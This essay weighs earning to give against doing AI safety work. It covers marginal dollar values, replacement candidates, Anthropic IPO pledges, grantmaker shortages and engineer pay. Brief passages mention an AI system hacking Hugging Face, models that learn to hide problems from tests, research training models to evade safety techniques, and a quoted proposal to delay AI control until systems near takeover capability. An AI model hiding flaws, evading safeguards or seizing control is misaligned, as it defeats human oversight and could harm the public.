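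An organisation's finances affect its answer even when the worker's value stays the same. Alice's work was worth $350,000 of the nonprofit's other spending, before subtracting her salary. Suppose the nonprofit then receives a large grant that halves the value of an extra dollar to it. Her work is now worth $700,000 of other spending, so the director's figure rises from $200,000 to $550,000, although Alice would do the same testing. If dollars are still as useful elsewhere as before, $550,000 at the nonprofit does only as much good as $275,000 elsewhere, so she should compare her $75,000 with $275,000.

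80,000 Hours drafted a better question, in which a genie offers the employer either a new applicant or a donation. The applicant would be as far ahead of the next-best person as the last successful applicant seemed to be, and the donation of $X would go to whichever organisations the employer names. This question accounts for the next-best candidate and lets the money go where it would do most good. It still leaves out what the other applicants would do, so Alice would have to ask about Leo separately.

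### Why employers reject people they seem to need

Organisations that valued their staff highly in the early surveys still turned away many applicants, partly because managing people takes time. 80,000 Hours imagines three candidates who would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of work a year, and assumes that each would take up $100,000 of management time. That leaves a net value of $50,000 for the first, $10,000 for the second and nothing for the third. The first produces only 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much to the employer, who could sensibly pay a lot to keep the first and still reject the third.

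Small organisations also limit how fast they grow. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, an EA Forum post from 80,000 Hours, explains that a team may have only a few places for new staff each year, because people need training before they can take on important work. One bad hire can undo the work of several good ones. Because places are few, hiring a slightly better person for each one can matter a lot, but many good applicants have to go elsewhere.

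A commenter on the post argued that these costs make earning to give look better, because a donor doesn't take up a manager's time. 80,000 Hours replied that donations that pay for new staff lead to the same costs. The commenter pointed out that organisations can also use donations to raise salaries, buy advertising or make grants. The commenter seems right about organisations that have reached their limit on hiring, since they have to spend any extra money on something else.

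They also disagreed about how much to subtract from a hire's value. 80,000 Hours guessed that hiring someone takes a month of senior staff time, which is worth about five months of a junior's time. Over three years, that reduces a junior hire's value by 14%, so the 2018 median would fall from $450,000 to about $390,000. The commenter thought job seekers should also subtract the cost of managing them after they start, while 80,000 Hours thought respondents had probably already subtracted it.

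Higher pay doesn't necessarily bring in more good candidates. One respondent in 2017 guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by only about 10% and total costs by about 30%, since existing staff would need rises too. Another said that hardly any other qualified people existed. If they were right, a donation couldn't easily buy a replacement for a good worker. That is a reason for people who already have an offer to take it, but we can't infer much from it about anyone else's chances of getting one.

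### Safety work that companies would do anyway

Even if nobody else could fill Alice's post at the nonprofit, an AI company might do the same tests itself. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026) argues that companies have commercial reasons to make their models safer, such as protecting their brands and avoiding lawsuits and regulation. They will spend money on safety until another dollar spent there would earn no more than a dollar spent on making models more capable. If someone else does part of this work, a company can do less. The essay concludes that commercially useful safety work has almost no net effect, whether a person does it inside a company, does it outside one or pays for it.

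Suppose companies would have done 80% of the work in the three-person example anyway, including the work that donations pay for. Taking the job would then add $24,000 a year instead of $120,000, and Alice's extra donations would add $15,000 instead of $75,000, so she should still take the job. But if she could donate to work that no company would pay for, her $75,000 would keep its full value, and earning to donate would be better than taking the job. The essay recommends funding policy advocacy and research on how to verify an international treaty. Alice could also look for a job in one of those areas.

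The claim that the net effect is close to zero is probably too strong. The essay itself accepts that people who care about catastrophic risks may do the work better than a company otherwise would. A company might be satisfied with a model that passes its tests, while these people would check whether it had learned to hide the problem. Some companies may also spend more on safety than commercial pressure requires.

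People also disagree about how much safety work companies would do by themselves. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a forum post, argues that the market has failed to reward safety. The equilibrium essay argues that commercial incentives for safety used to be weak but have grown much stronger since an AI system hacked the company Hugging Face. In a comment on the EA Forum, Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, distinguishes safety work that also makes a product more competitive, which companies will do anyway, from work that performance doesn't require, which is neglected.

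The equilibrium essay also argues, more controversially, that preventing small accidents could reduce later efforts to prevent large ones, because visible accidents make companies and governments take safety more seriously. It even suggests that companies should perhaps wait to use some methods of controlling AI systems until those systems are nearly capable of taking over. Waiting would be dangerous, because somebody would have to recognise that moment and governments would have to respond well to the accidents. The accidents could also do serious harm themselves.

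Alice can apply the simpler argument without settling any of this. She could ask the nonprofit which of its tests AI companies already run or would pay for, and give those tests less weight when she compares the job with her donations.

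## How scarce money is compared with people

Alice's $75,000 a year buys more safety work if good projects lack funding than if other donors have already paid for the best ones. In the rule v > λ(e + w), λ, the value of a marginal dollar, captures this difference. A higher λ means that more people should earn to give and fewer should do the work. Nobody can look up λ, so people usually argue about it indirectly, by asking whether AI safety is short of money or people.

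### Short of money, people or both

80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (Todd, 2015) gives the most careful definitions. A field is talent-constrained for a type of worker if adding one paid worker of that type would create much more progress than adding money equal to the salary, so that v is much larger than λw. A field is funding-constrained if more money would buy substantial progress, meaning that λ is high.

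A field can be both talent-constrained and funding-constrained, because talent constraint depends on the ratio of a person's output to what their salary could otherwise buy, while funding constraint depends on the size of λ. Suppose $100,000 would pay a junior researcher who is ready to start and would produce 10 units of work a year. An experienced research director would cost $200,000 and produce 100 units. The director's salary could otherwise pay for two juniors, who would produce 20 units, so the field is talent-constrained for directors. It isn't talent-constrained for juniors, because a junior produces exactly what the same salary could otherwise buy. The field is also funding-constrained, because every extra $100,000 adds 10 units.

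If a donor then pays for every junior worth hiring, the next $100,000 might buy only 2 units. The field would no longer be short of money, but it would still be as short of directors as before.

In 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note to the article saying that "talent gaps" had confused people, and that it was more useful to name the particular skills a field lacks. AI safety organizations, for example, turn away thousands of junior applicants but struggle to find people who can supervise them. Calling the field "talent-constrained" is therefore accurate, but it misleads most people who hear it.

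### Ten years of changing advice

Todd argued in a 2015 article that effective altruists put too much weight on earning to give because their movement had begun by asking how to spend money well. One of his examples was AI safety. Elon Musk had recently donated $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which was all it thought the remaining good proposals needed. Other wealthy people wanted to fund researchers but doubted there were enough good ones. Higher salaries would not help much, because the skills took years to learn and few people were interested. Todd expected the imbalance to last because any donor can fill a funding gap once somebody points it out, while building a team that funders trust takes years.

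At about the same time, MacAskill, Todd and two colleagues each guessed what share of altruistic graduates from a good university should aim to earn to give in the long run. The average and the median were both 15%. A year later, only 10% of the people at a large effective altruism conference planned to earn to give, and MacAskill warned that the community might be overcorrecting.

One of MacAskill's reasons was that large donors often limit the share of an organisation's budget they will pay. If a foundation will pay up to half, each dollar from another donor allows it to add a dollar. A small donor's dollar then buys two dollars of work, less whatever good the foundation's dollar would have done elsewhere.

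In 2021, the FTX fortune made money seem plentiful. The company collapsed the next year, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later went to prison for fraud. Charities that had counted on grants from its Future Fund lost them, and some faced attempts to recover money they had already received. One person in AI safety recalled that many people had left well-paid jobs to start organisations. When the FTX money disappeared, more projects had to compete for about as much funding as before. These people had planned for a low λ, but they helped to raise it by leaving those jobs to start projects that needed funding.

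By January 2025, good projects were again going unfunded. Todd (2025) described the gaps in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, drawing on his experience recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from one foundation, Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures, which had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether digital minds could be sentient. Todd guessed that organisations doing such work could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money and had to meet a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give $5–15 million, gave over $19 million, and still could not fill all the gaps.

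This suggests that λ differed between donors. A donor who agreed with Good Ventures on what to fund could add little that Good Ventures would not have paid for anyway. But one who thought Good Ventures was wrong about the think tanks could do up to three times as much good per dollar by funding them. Todd expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, which is about now.

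### The Anthropic and OpenAI money

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It reached a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share.

Other money may follow. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) cites estimates for a fund that Anthropic is endowing with 5% of its shares, employees' pledges, and the shares the company will add to match employees' gifts. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) says the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion in May.

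| Source of money | Estimated value | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | Founders can revoke it; recipients and dates are open |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion at about $95 a share | No lobbying or political giving |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | $23 billion | Many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
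| Anthropic's matching gifts | $53 billion | Only for gifts to charities |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $220 billion in May 2026 | Mostly shares in one company |

All these figures depend on share prices. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the same pledge in October, using the price from Anthropic's last private funding round. The pledge's value rose by over $30 billion in a month, although the founders pledged no more shares. They hold about 1.69 billion shares and have pledged 80% of them, so each $10 change in the share price changes the pledge's value by about $13.5 billion. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and had fallen to $88.30 by the end of that week.

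Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) cites a range of $37–100 billion from the same source. These are estimates of what people intend to give to all causes, from vaccines to universities.

Very little of the money is committed to AI safety. The founders have not committed to particular recipients. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic will continue its safety research in-house. One use Anthropic has suggested for the fund is dealing with AI's effects on workers. Coefficient Giving also expects much more money for global health, and in July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds health programmes in poor countries, to $1 billion.

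Still, even 3% of $37 billion would be $1.1 billion a year for AI safety. Julian Hazell, who until recently made grants at Coefficient Giving, expected all the field's grantmakers together to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. If the total is not far above that, the extra money would roughly double the field's philanthropic funding.

### From more money to fewer earners

Many people conclude that fewer should now earn to give. The argument needs five premises:

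1. Donors will give the money they have pledged.
2. It will arrive during the years when the person would be earning.
3. Enough of it will go to the kind of AI safety work that the person would have funded.
4. The extra money will lower λ, because donors fund the best projects first and equally good new ones won't appear fast enough.
5. The person's own work won't lose value as quickly as their donations.

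Suppose Owen, an engineer, has the same two offers as Alice. Working at the nonprofit would then cost the field $225,000 a year, counting the donations he would no longer make and the salary the nonprofit would pay him. At today's λ, his testing would be worth as much as $180,000 of donations, so he should earn to give instead.

Suppose AI safety funding doubles. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of value, λ halves. The $225,000 is then worth as much as $112,500 is today, and Owen should do the testing. If the chance of the doubling is q, the expected value of the $225,000 is 225,000 × (1 − q/2) in today's dollars. That falls below $180,000 when q is more than 40%.

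If Owen is 80% sure of each of the first four premises, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 41%, which is barely enough. The chance is probably higher, because the premises probably aren't independent. A strong share price, for example, would make donors more likely both to give and to give soon. But one more serious doubt would make the software job the better choice again.

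The argument also changes the choice only for people near the boundary. An engineer whose testing was worth $400,000 should do the testing whether or not the money comes, and one whose testing was worth $50,000 should keep earning even if λ halves.

New money could make Owen's own work more valuable, since a nonprofit that can afford computers and colleagues gets more from each engineer. But it could also make his work less valuable by attracting hundreds of other engineers, some of them better than he is. Both effects have occurred in other fields, and which is larger probably depends on how rare a person's skills are.

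Owen could keep the software job for another year and see what donors do before deciding, since most of the employees' shares become available during 2027. The people who left their jobs for the FTX money didn't wait. But a year's delay also has a downside if his work is urgent.

### Whether the money will come

Anthropic told investors in its filing that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable. Even if nobody revokes a pledge, a fall in the share price would shrink the founders' gifts, the fund and the matching programme together, as Canelakes (2026) emphasises in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

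The comparison with FTX is only partly fair. Kaufman, the former Google engineer who now works on pandemic detection, pointed out to Transformer that Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately, so if the company failed, charities would lose future donations but would not have to return past ones. Transformer, a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported this in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* The editor of *Inside Philanthropy* told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy, but expected Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually.

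Holders may have to wait a long time to sell most of their shares. MarketWatch's figures from the prospectus imply that they will be free to sell about 1.6 billion shares by early February 2027, roughly a tenth of the shares under selling restrictions. They can sell another 1.7 billion soon after the company reports its annual results, and the rest in stages over the following year.

Even after selling, donors may not pass the money on. Many use donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor a tax deduction as soon as money goes in. Private foundations have to distribute at least 5% of their assets each year, but donor-advised funds have no such rule (commentary in Fortune, 2026). The firms that run the accounts also earn fees on the money that stays. The head of Daffy, one of these firms, told Pollard that young AI workers are giving now, but Daffy gains when donors use its accounts,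 so this is weaker evidence than a record of grants paid.

How much a delay matters depends on how long a person will keep working. Someone in their last five years of earning could reasonably ignore money that will arrive in 2032, but a student choosing a career for the next thirty years shouldn't.

### What the new money may not fund

Transformer expects donations from Anthropic's staff to favour work that fits the company's view of AI safety, such as alignment research and tests of AI models. PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, will probably get little of the money, as will the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another critic of the AI companies. Nobody yet has data on where the money will go. But this pattern could arise without any corruption, because people who think Anthropic is making the world more dangerous are less likely to work there.

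Some organisations refuse money connected to AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and in practice it has usually been stricter. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from AI companies.

For these organisations, λ could stay high while it falls for everyone else. An engineer at an ordinary software company can give METR money that an Anthropic founder cannot. So the Anthropic fortune gives Alice much less reason to stop earning if she thinks the best use of money is independent testing or campaigning for a pause than if she would have funded alignment research.

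Politics is harder for large donors to fund. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns, and Anthropic has ruled out political uses of its fund. American law also caps how much each person may give directly to a candidate. If the cap is $3,500, a billionaire can give a campaign only that much, while a hundred engineers can together give it $350,000. Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 to four candidates' campaigns by March 2026.

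These caps favour having many donors, but those donors don't need to be earning to give. Someone on the nonprofit's $150,000 salary could also afford $3,500. A large income helps only a donor who supports many candidates and groups, and even that doesn't require a trader's salary. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000 to such causes in 2025, more than their income that year.

Donors can also give in ways the caps don't limit. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. Groups that mainly lobby can accept gifts of any size from individuals, but foundations can give them little and Anthropic doesn't match employees' donations to them. Alice's donations would therefore be worth more to such a group than to a charity that a dozen foundations could fund.

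### Giving now or later

In December 2025, Kaufman was considering donating from his savings on top of the half of his income he normally gives, because he expected Anthropic's employees to donate much more money within a few years.

He imagined a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now, bringing the charity's budget to $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year, or give half each year, bringing it to $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The second $100,000 adds 9% to the charity's budget if given this year and 1% if given next year. If equal percentage increases are equally valuable, giving it this year does almost nine times as much good.

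Early funding can also help an organisation use later money well, for instance by paying for a manager who can then train ten new staff. Kaufman wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

Large funders can follow the same advice, which makes it less valuable for small ones. If Coefficient Giving expects a rush of donations in 2028, it can spend more in 2026, and its chief executive said in July that it wanted to spend faster for this reason. In theory, it should keep shifting spending to earlier years until a dollar does equal good in every year. But it has too few staff to make the grants, and it won't fund everything that Kaufman would. I expect most of the advantage of giving early to remain for small projects and for work that large funders avoid.

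Kaufman's argument applies to money that people already have. Someone who takes a software job today to donate will make most of their donations after the rush begins, when donations are worth less. The argument therefore supports giving savings early and then moving into direct work, as long as the donor keeps enough to live on while changing jobs. In December 2026 there is still a little time to give before the rush, since most of the employees' shares are locked until spring and grants take months to arrange after that.

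### The people who choose the grants

Large donations usually pay for work only after a grantmaker has found somewhere to send them. In March 2026, Hazell spent 20 minutes roughly estimating how many people worldwide were making AI safety grants full-time. He arrived at only 30 to 60, and thought a broader definition might give 70 to 90. If 30 to 60 people had $1 billion a year to direct, each would be responsible for about $17–33 million.

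At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw his colleagues reject or delay proposals that were probably good enough to fund, because nobody had time to assess them. Some better evidence comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, which roughly tripled its staff in about a year. Its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and the team thought they still did about as much good per dollar. If good projects had been running out, the extra grants should have done less. But the team was judging its own recent grants, and most of those projects have not had time to succeed or fail.

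A shortage of grantmakers changes λ. Suppose 50 grantmakers can each handle $20 million a year, and donors offer $1.5 billion. The grantmakers can place $1 billion, which leaves $500 million unspent that year. If Alice gives $75,000 to one of their funds, her donation also goes unspent and adds nothing this year. Another grantmaker could place $20 million of the unspent money. The field would probably have spent that money later, so the gain is only the value that the delay would have lost. If a year's delay loses a tenth of the money's value, the new grantmaker adds the same value as $2 million in donations, before subtracting salary, which is far more than most engineers could give.

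The estimate depends on the next $20 million of grants being nearly as good as the last, and on the new grantmaker being as capable as the others. Hazell also had a reason to see the job as important, since he was leaving Coefficient Giving to work on grantmaking strategy at another funder. He did say that most people in AI safety should do other work.

Good grantmakers notice important work that nobody is doing, and they can judge whether a plan makes sense and whether its founder is likely to succeed. They have to explain their reasons to senior people who know less about the subject. They also need to enjoy working on many topics, because the job rarely allows six months on one question. Hazell thought people with technical skills were especially likely to overlook the job. Someone like Alice might know enough about security to start a grant programme that a generalist could not. But the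 hiring rounds are very competitive, and much of the work is invisible outside the funder.

Alice could do a little of this without changing jobs. Todd noted that large funders easily miss new organisations that need less than $250,000, grants to individuals, and anything urgent. A donor who finds such a project and pays for its first few months can later introduce it to a foundation. Finding these projects takes evenings of reading and phone calls, and not every engineer would be good at it. For those who are good at it, λ is higher than for a donor who sends the same cheque to a fund with a queue.

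### Buying research from AI systems

Until recently, funders could buy research only by paying people to do it, so more money achieved little if the right people did not exist. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little help, may be changing this.

If a safety researcher used $2,000 of AI a day for 240 working days a year, the annual cost would be $480,000, more than three times the salary the nonprofit has offered Alice. Her $75,000 would pay for less than eight weeks of that use. For 500 such researchers, the cost would be $240 million a year, well above what Coefficient Giving's technical team granted in 2025. If the field could use this much AI and get good value from it, it would have room for far more money, and λ would fall more slowly as donations arrived.

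Researchers would get good value only if they could hand over much of their work. A well-defined experiment may be easy to delegate, but deciding what to study is probably harder.

Agents also need people to check their work. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and the researcher has to redo the task whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds a quarter of the time, it saves an average of 45 minutes of work, so delegating wastes 15 minutes per task once checking is included. If it succeeds half the time, it saves an average of 90 minutes, so delegating saves 30 minutes overall. Better agents can therefore make AI labour worth buying when it wasn't before. But this assumes that checking always catches a failure. In safety research, a flawed test for deception can look just like a sound one, so checking may take longer and need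 a more experienced person.

The effect on Owen depends on what he would do at the nonprofit. If he would mostly run experiments designed by other people, agents may soon do much of that work. His v would fall while λ rose, and both changes would favour earning money to pay for the agents. If he could choose the experiments and tell when a result was wrong, cheap agents would make his own work more valuable, because each hour of his judgement would direct more research, and he should be more willing to give up the software salary.

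AI labour also complicates Kaufman's advice to give early. Todd suggested in 2025 that donors might later be able to spend very large sums on alignment research that scales with funding. A donor who expects AI agents to do most safety research well by 2028 might save for that, since money could then buy work that isn't available now. But the founders' billions may also be available by then, and could pay for all the AI labour the field's researchers can check.

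## The opportunity cost of skilled machine-learning engineers

The choice between funding AI safety work and doing it is hardest to judge for machine-learning engineers, who build and train AI systems. In the rule v > λ(e + w), a good engineer has a large v because safety organisations need the skill, and a large e because industry pays so much for it. A modest change in λ, or in the quality of the other candidates, can therefore change which option is better.

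Industry and AI safety employers want similar people. Google's advertisement for a senior industry job, *Staff Software Engineer, Generative AI, Core Machine Learning* (2026), calls for eight years of software development and five years leading machine-learning work such as evaluating and fine-tuning models. Anthropic's advertisement for a safety job, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, calls for significant engineering experience but only some familiarity with safety research. One project it lists is training language models to get round Anthropic's own safety techniques and seeing how well they succeed.

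### What companies pay

The table gives advertised yearly salaries in the United States, before any shares or bonuses.

| Job | Kind of work | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment research | Safety | $350,000–500,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment research | Safety | $295,000–500,000 |
| OpenAI, safety of AI agents | Safety | $380,000–500,000 |
| Google DeepMind, safety and alignment | Safety | $174,000–252,000 |
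| Anthropic, training reward models | Product | $350,000–500,000 |
| Google, senior machine-learning engineer | Product | $207,000–300,000 |
| X, senior machine-learning engineer | Product | $207,000–290,000 |

Anthropic advertises the same salary range for alignment research as for training reward models, which score a model's answers during training. An engineer there would lose no advertised salary by moving to safety. OpenAI's range for alignment research starts slightly lower, while its range for work on agents starts higher. The *Opportunities Board* lists a lower salary at Google DeepMind than Google offers a senior engineer, but the two jobs may not be at the same level. X, which has the same owner as Google, advertises almost the same pay in *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Early Stage Supply Chain Project*. The big drop in salary comes from moving to a nonprofit like the one that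 offered Alice $150,000.

Shares can be worth more than salary. OpenAI's British company employed an average of 110 people in 2025, at a cost of about £2.3 million each, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* splits the total into £87 million of salaries and £168 million of shares, or about £790,000 and £1.5 million per person. Stripe, a technology company that does not develop leading AI models, paid its British staff an average salary of £180,800, according to The Irish Times' *Stripe UK employees paid average salary of £180,800 in 2025* (2026).

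Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, citing the company's prospectus, that Anthropic's staff cost an average of $106,920 each per month in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly $1.3 million a year, and the figure does not separate cash from shares. The average covers all employees, not just engineers, and a few huge awards could raise it substantially.

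Some of the best-known offers are far above even these averages, and an ordinary engineer can learn almost nothing about their own prospects from them. In 2025, news reports said that Meta had offered leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. OpenAI's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic confirmed that Meta was making offers, but Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. The Chinese essay on AI salaries *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) recounts the dispute. Kabir mentions another researcher whose package from Meta was reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year.

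Cash and shares also differ in when a donor can use them. An employee can donate from a salary every month, but shares in a private company may be hard to sell for years. 宁明亮Seerning points out that the price in the latest funding round is only what investors paid, and that ordinary employees can end up with worthless options if a larger company hires their company's leaders and leaves the business behind.

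### Three costs of leaving industry

Suppose Priya, an experienced engineer, can choose between a job at a software company and one at a safety nonprofit. She would live on the same amount in either job. The tax figures are rough assumptions that allow for some relief on her donations.

| | Software company | Safety nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, including shares she can sell | $450,000 | $160,000 |
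| Tax | $130,000 | $40,000 |
| Living costs | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Donations | $200,000 | $0 |

Priya would earn $290,000 a year less at the nonprofit. AI safety would lose only $200,000 a year in donations, because the rest of the difference would have gone to tax. Employing her would also cost the nonprofit $200,000 a year, with $160,000 for her salary and $40,000 for benefits, equipment and other expenses.

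Only the last two costs, e and w in the rule, belong in the community's calculation, and they add up to $400,000. Adding the lost pay would give $690,000 and count the donations twice, since Priya would have made them out of that pay. The lost pay still matters to Priya, who may not want to accept it or may quit after a few years. If the nonprofit has to raise her salary by $50,000 to keep her, w rises by $50,000 and the community bears that part of the cost.

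The donation figure, e, is the easiest one to overestimate, because an engineer may count her whole salary. Priya earns $450,000, but she has $320,000 after tax and can spare $200,000 of that. She may also give less than she can afford. If she would put half of the $200,000 towards a house, e is $100,000. If she would give all of it but has a 25% chance of losing interest soon after she starts, the expected figure is $150,000 a year.

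80,000 Hours thinks people are more likely to stop donating when their colleagues care little about doing good, and suggests making a public pledge and spending time with other donors. When it began, it was very worried that people would stop, but it has since seen many keep to their plans. Some employers also match donations, which raises e at no cost to the engineer. If Priya's company matched the first $20,000 she gave, her donations would be worth $220,000 to the field.

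If Priya's work in industry would itself make AI more dangerous, she should turn it down rather than try to make up for the harm with donations.

### When Priya should take the nonprofit job

The answer depends on λ and on who else the nonprofit could hire. The following assumptions make it possible to work out each case:

1. Priya would produce 100 units of safety work a year at the nonprofit.
2. She would donate $200,000 a year from industry and nothing from the nonprofit job.
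3. The nonprofit will spend $200,000 a year on the post whoever fills it.
4. If she turns it down, the next-best candidate will take it and do either 50% or 90% as much.
5. If she accepts, that candidate will neither work in AI safety nor donate to it.

The nonprofit pays the same salary whether it hires Priya or the other candidate, so the salary doesn't affect the comparison. Her donations should be compared with how much more her work would contribute than the other candidate's. If her work is worth 100 units, she adds 50 by taking the job from someone half as good, and 10 by taking it from someone 90% as good.

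In the table, λ is the number of units that another $100,000 would buy. The last column gives the yearly donation at which earning and working would do equal good. Priya should earn if she could donate more than that and work if she could donate less.

| λ per $100,000 | Next-best candidate | Her work adds | Her donations add | Better choice | Break-even donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (high) | 50% as good | 50 | 80 | Earn | $125,000 |
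| 40 (high) | 90% as good | 10 | 80 | Earn | $25,000 |
| 10 (middling) | 50% as good | 50 | 20 | Work | $500,000 |
| 10 (middling) | 90% as good | 10 | 20 | Earn | $100,000 |
| 1 (near zero) | 50% as good | 50 | 2 | Work | $5 million |
| 1 (near zero) | 90% as good | 10 | 2 | Work | $1 million |

When money is very scarce, Priya should earn no matter who would replace her. When it is plentiful, she should work even if she is only slightly better than her replacement. In between, the choice depends on how good the replacement is. With her $200,000 fixed, she should earn if λ is above 25 when the replacement is half as good as she is, or above 5 when they are 90% as good. So if new donors halved λ from 10 to 5, she would no longer have a reason to prefer earning to working in the 90% case.

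At λ = 10, Priya breaks even against someone 80% as good as she is. The 2024 survey of effective altruism organisations suggested that the second choice for a job would provide about two-thirds of the first choice's value on average. Against a candidate like that, Priya adds about 33 units by working, so earning to give would be better only if she could donate more than $333,000 a year. But software engineers may face stronger competition than average. When 80,000 Hours wrote about comparative advantage, it had the impression that software engineering was a fairly common skill among effective altruists.

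Two of the assumptions can change the results. The third assumption has the nonprofit fill the post even when the money would do more good elsewhere. At λ = 40, the $200,000 could buy 80 units of other work, so the nonprofit shouldn't spend it on somebody who produces 50. If the post would otherwise stay empty, hiring Priya would produce 100 units with money that could have bought 80, so she would add only 20. The break-even donation would then fall from $125,000 to $50,000, which makes the case for earning even stronger.

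The fifth assumption matters more in the middle of the table. Suppose the candidate who is 90% as good would donate $150,000 a year if Priya took the job. At λ = 10, those donations are worth 15 units, so Priya adds 25 units in total by taking the job and should accept. She would break even if the other candidate gave $100,000. So an engineer with a strong rival for a job should try to find out what the rival would do instead.

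If nobody else could do the job, Priya should take it when her 100 units exceed what the $400,000 in donations and employment costs would buy elsewhere. She breaks even at λ = 25, as she does when the next-best candidate is half as good. The break-even points match because her donations equal the cost of filling the post. At λ = 25, that cost would buy 50 units elsewhere, so the nonprofit gains nothing by hiring someone who produces 50.

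### Comparing yourself with people who could give $500,000

Todd says in the article on comparative advantage that some people in direct work could donate over $500,000 a year. His remark matters even more to someone who could donate only $100,000.

Suppose Rosa could donate $500,000 a year but instead does safety work in a post that costs $200,000 a year and that nobody else could fill. If she has chosen correctly, her work must do more good than another $700,000 in funding would. Tom could donate $100,000 a year, and an equally expensive post would stay empty without him, so his work only has to do more good than $300,000 in funding. If Rosa is right to do safety work, Tom should do it too as long as he would be at least 43% (three-sevenths) as productive as she is.

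If someone else would fill each post, the salaries cancel out and the threshold is even lower. Rosa's improvement on her replacement then has to be worth more than $500,000, and Tom's more than $100,000. He should work if he improves on his replacement by at least a fifth as much as she does.

But Rosa might have chosen badly. Suppose she produces 100 units of work, Tom would produce 90 in the same job, and whoever doesn't get the job will earn and donate. If Tom does the job instead, the field loses 10 units but gains an extra $400,000 in donations, which buys 40 units at λ = 10. Tom should apply, and Rosa should go back to industry if he gets the job. People like Rosa therefore give Tom a reason to consider direct work in either case, although he still needs a job offer.

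80,000 Hours suggests asking hiring managers how your earning power compares with that of the other applicants. If yours is much higher, that is evidence for earning to give. The same article recommends that people earn to give if they seem less capable than those already doing the work, or if they have tried and failed to get a direct job. An engineer who could donate $100,000 might easily fail to get a direct job, because the field can supervise so few junior researchers.

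### How Jeff Kaufman changed careers

At Google, Kaufman gave away about half of his $250,000 salary. He and his wife, Julia Wise, have pledged to donate 30% of their income every year, though they have usually aimed for as much as 50%. In December 2022, he said they had given about $2 million over the previous 13 years, half of it to charities that GiveWell recommends. Assuming that $5,000 saves a life, he estimated that this half had saved about 200 people.

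He enjoyed the work at Google but left in 2022 for the wastewater project, the Nucleic Acid Observatory.

80,000 Hours calculated that donating $125,000 from a $250,000 salary would leave $125,000 to live on, but this ignores tax. The true amount would have been lower, so few engineers with a family could give that much without a partner's income or low living costs. An engineer who wanted to keep $125,000 after tax would have had less to donate, so the causes they supported would have lost less money if they left the job.

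Kaufman's move doesn't show that an AI safety engineer should do the same, because he went into biosecurity, where λ and the supply of workers may be different. The couple's belief that their work now does more good than their donations is also hard to check. They had already donated the $2 million when he changed jobs, so he gave up only the donations he would have made afterwards. An engineer who can do both kinds of work can likewise start with one and switch to the other later.

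### Safety jobs that pay enough to donate from

Priya's choice would be easier if an AI company offered her a safety job. Suppose Anthropic paid her $400,000, near the bottom of its advertised range. If tax took $120,000 and she still lived on $120,000, she could donate $160,000. AI safety would lose only $40,000 a year in donations if she left the software company.

If she would again produce 100 units and the next-best candidate 90, taking the post adds 10 units. At λ = 10, the lost $40,000 would have bought only 4 units, so she should accept. Under the same assumptions, she should have turned down the nonprofit, where the field would have lost 20 units.

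Anthropic also gives its staff shares and matches the ones they donate. Canelakes reports that about half of employees take part, and that the company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. If Priya donated $20,000 of shares with a one-for-one match, charities would receive $40,000, and her total would return to $200,000. With a three-for-one match, $10,000 of shares would be enough. She would have to wait until she could transfer the shares. Their price swung by more than $30 in the first three days of trading, so she shouldn't commit to a fixed sum.

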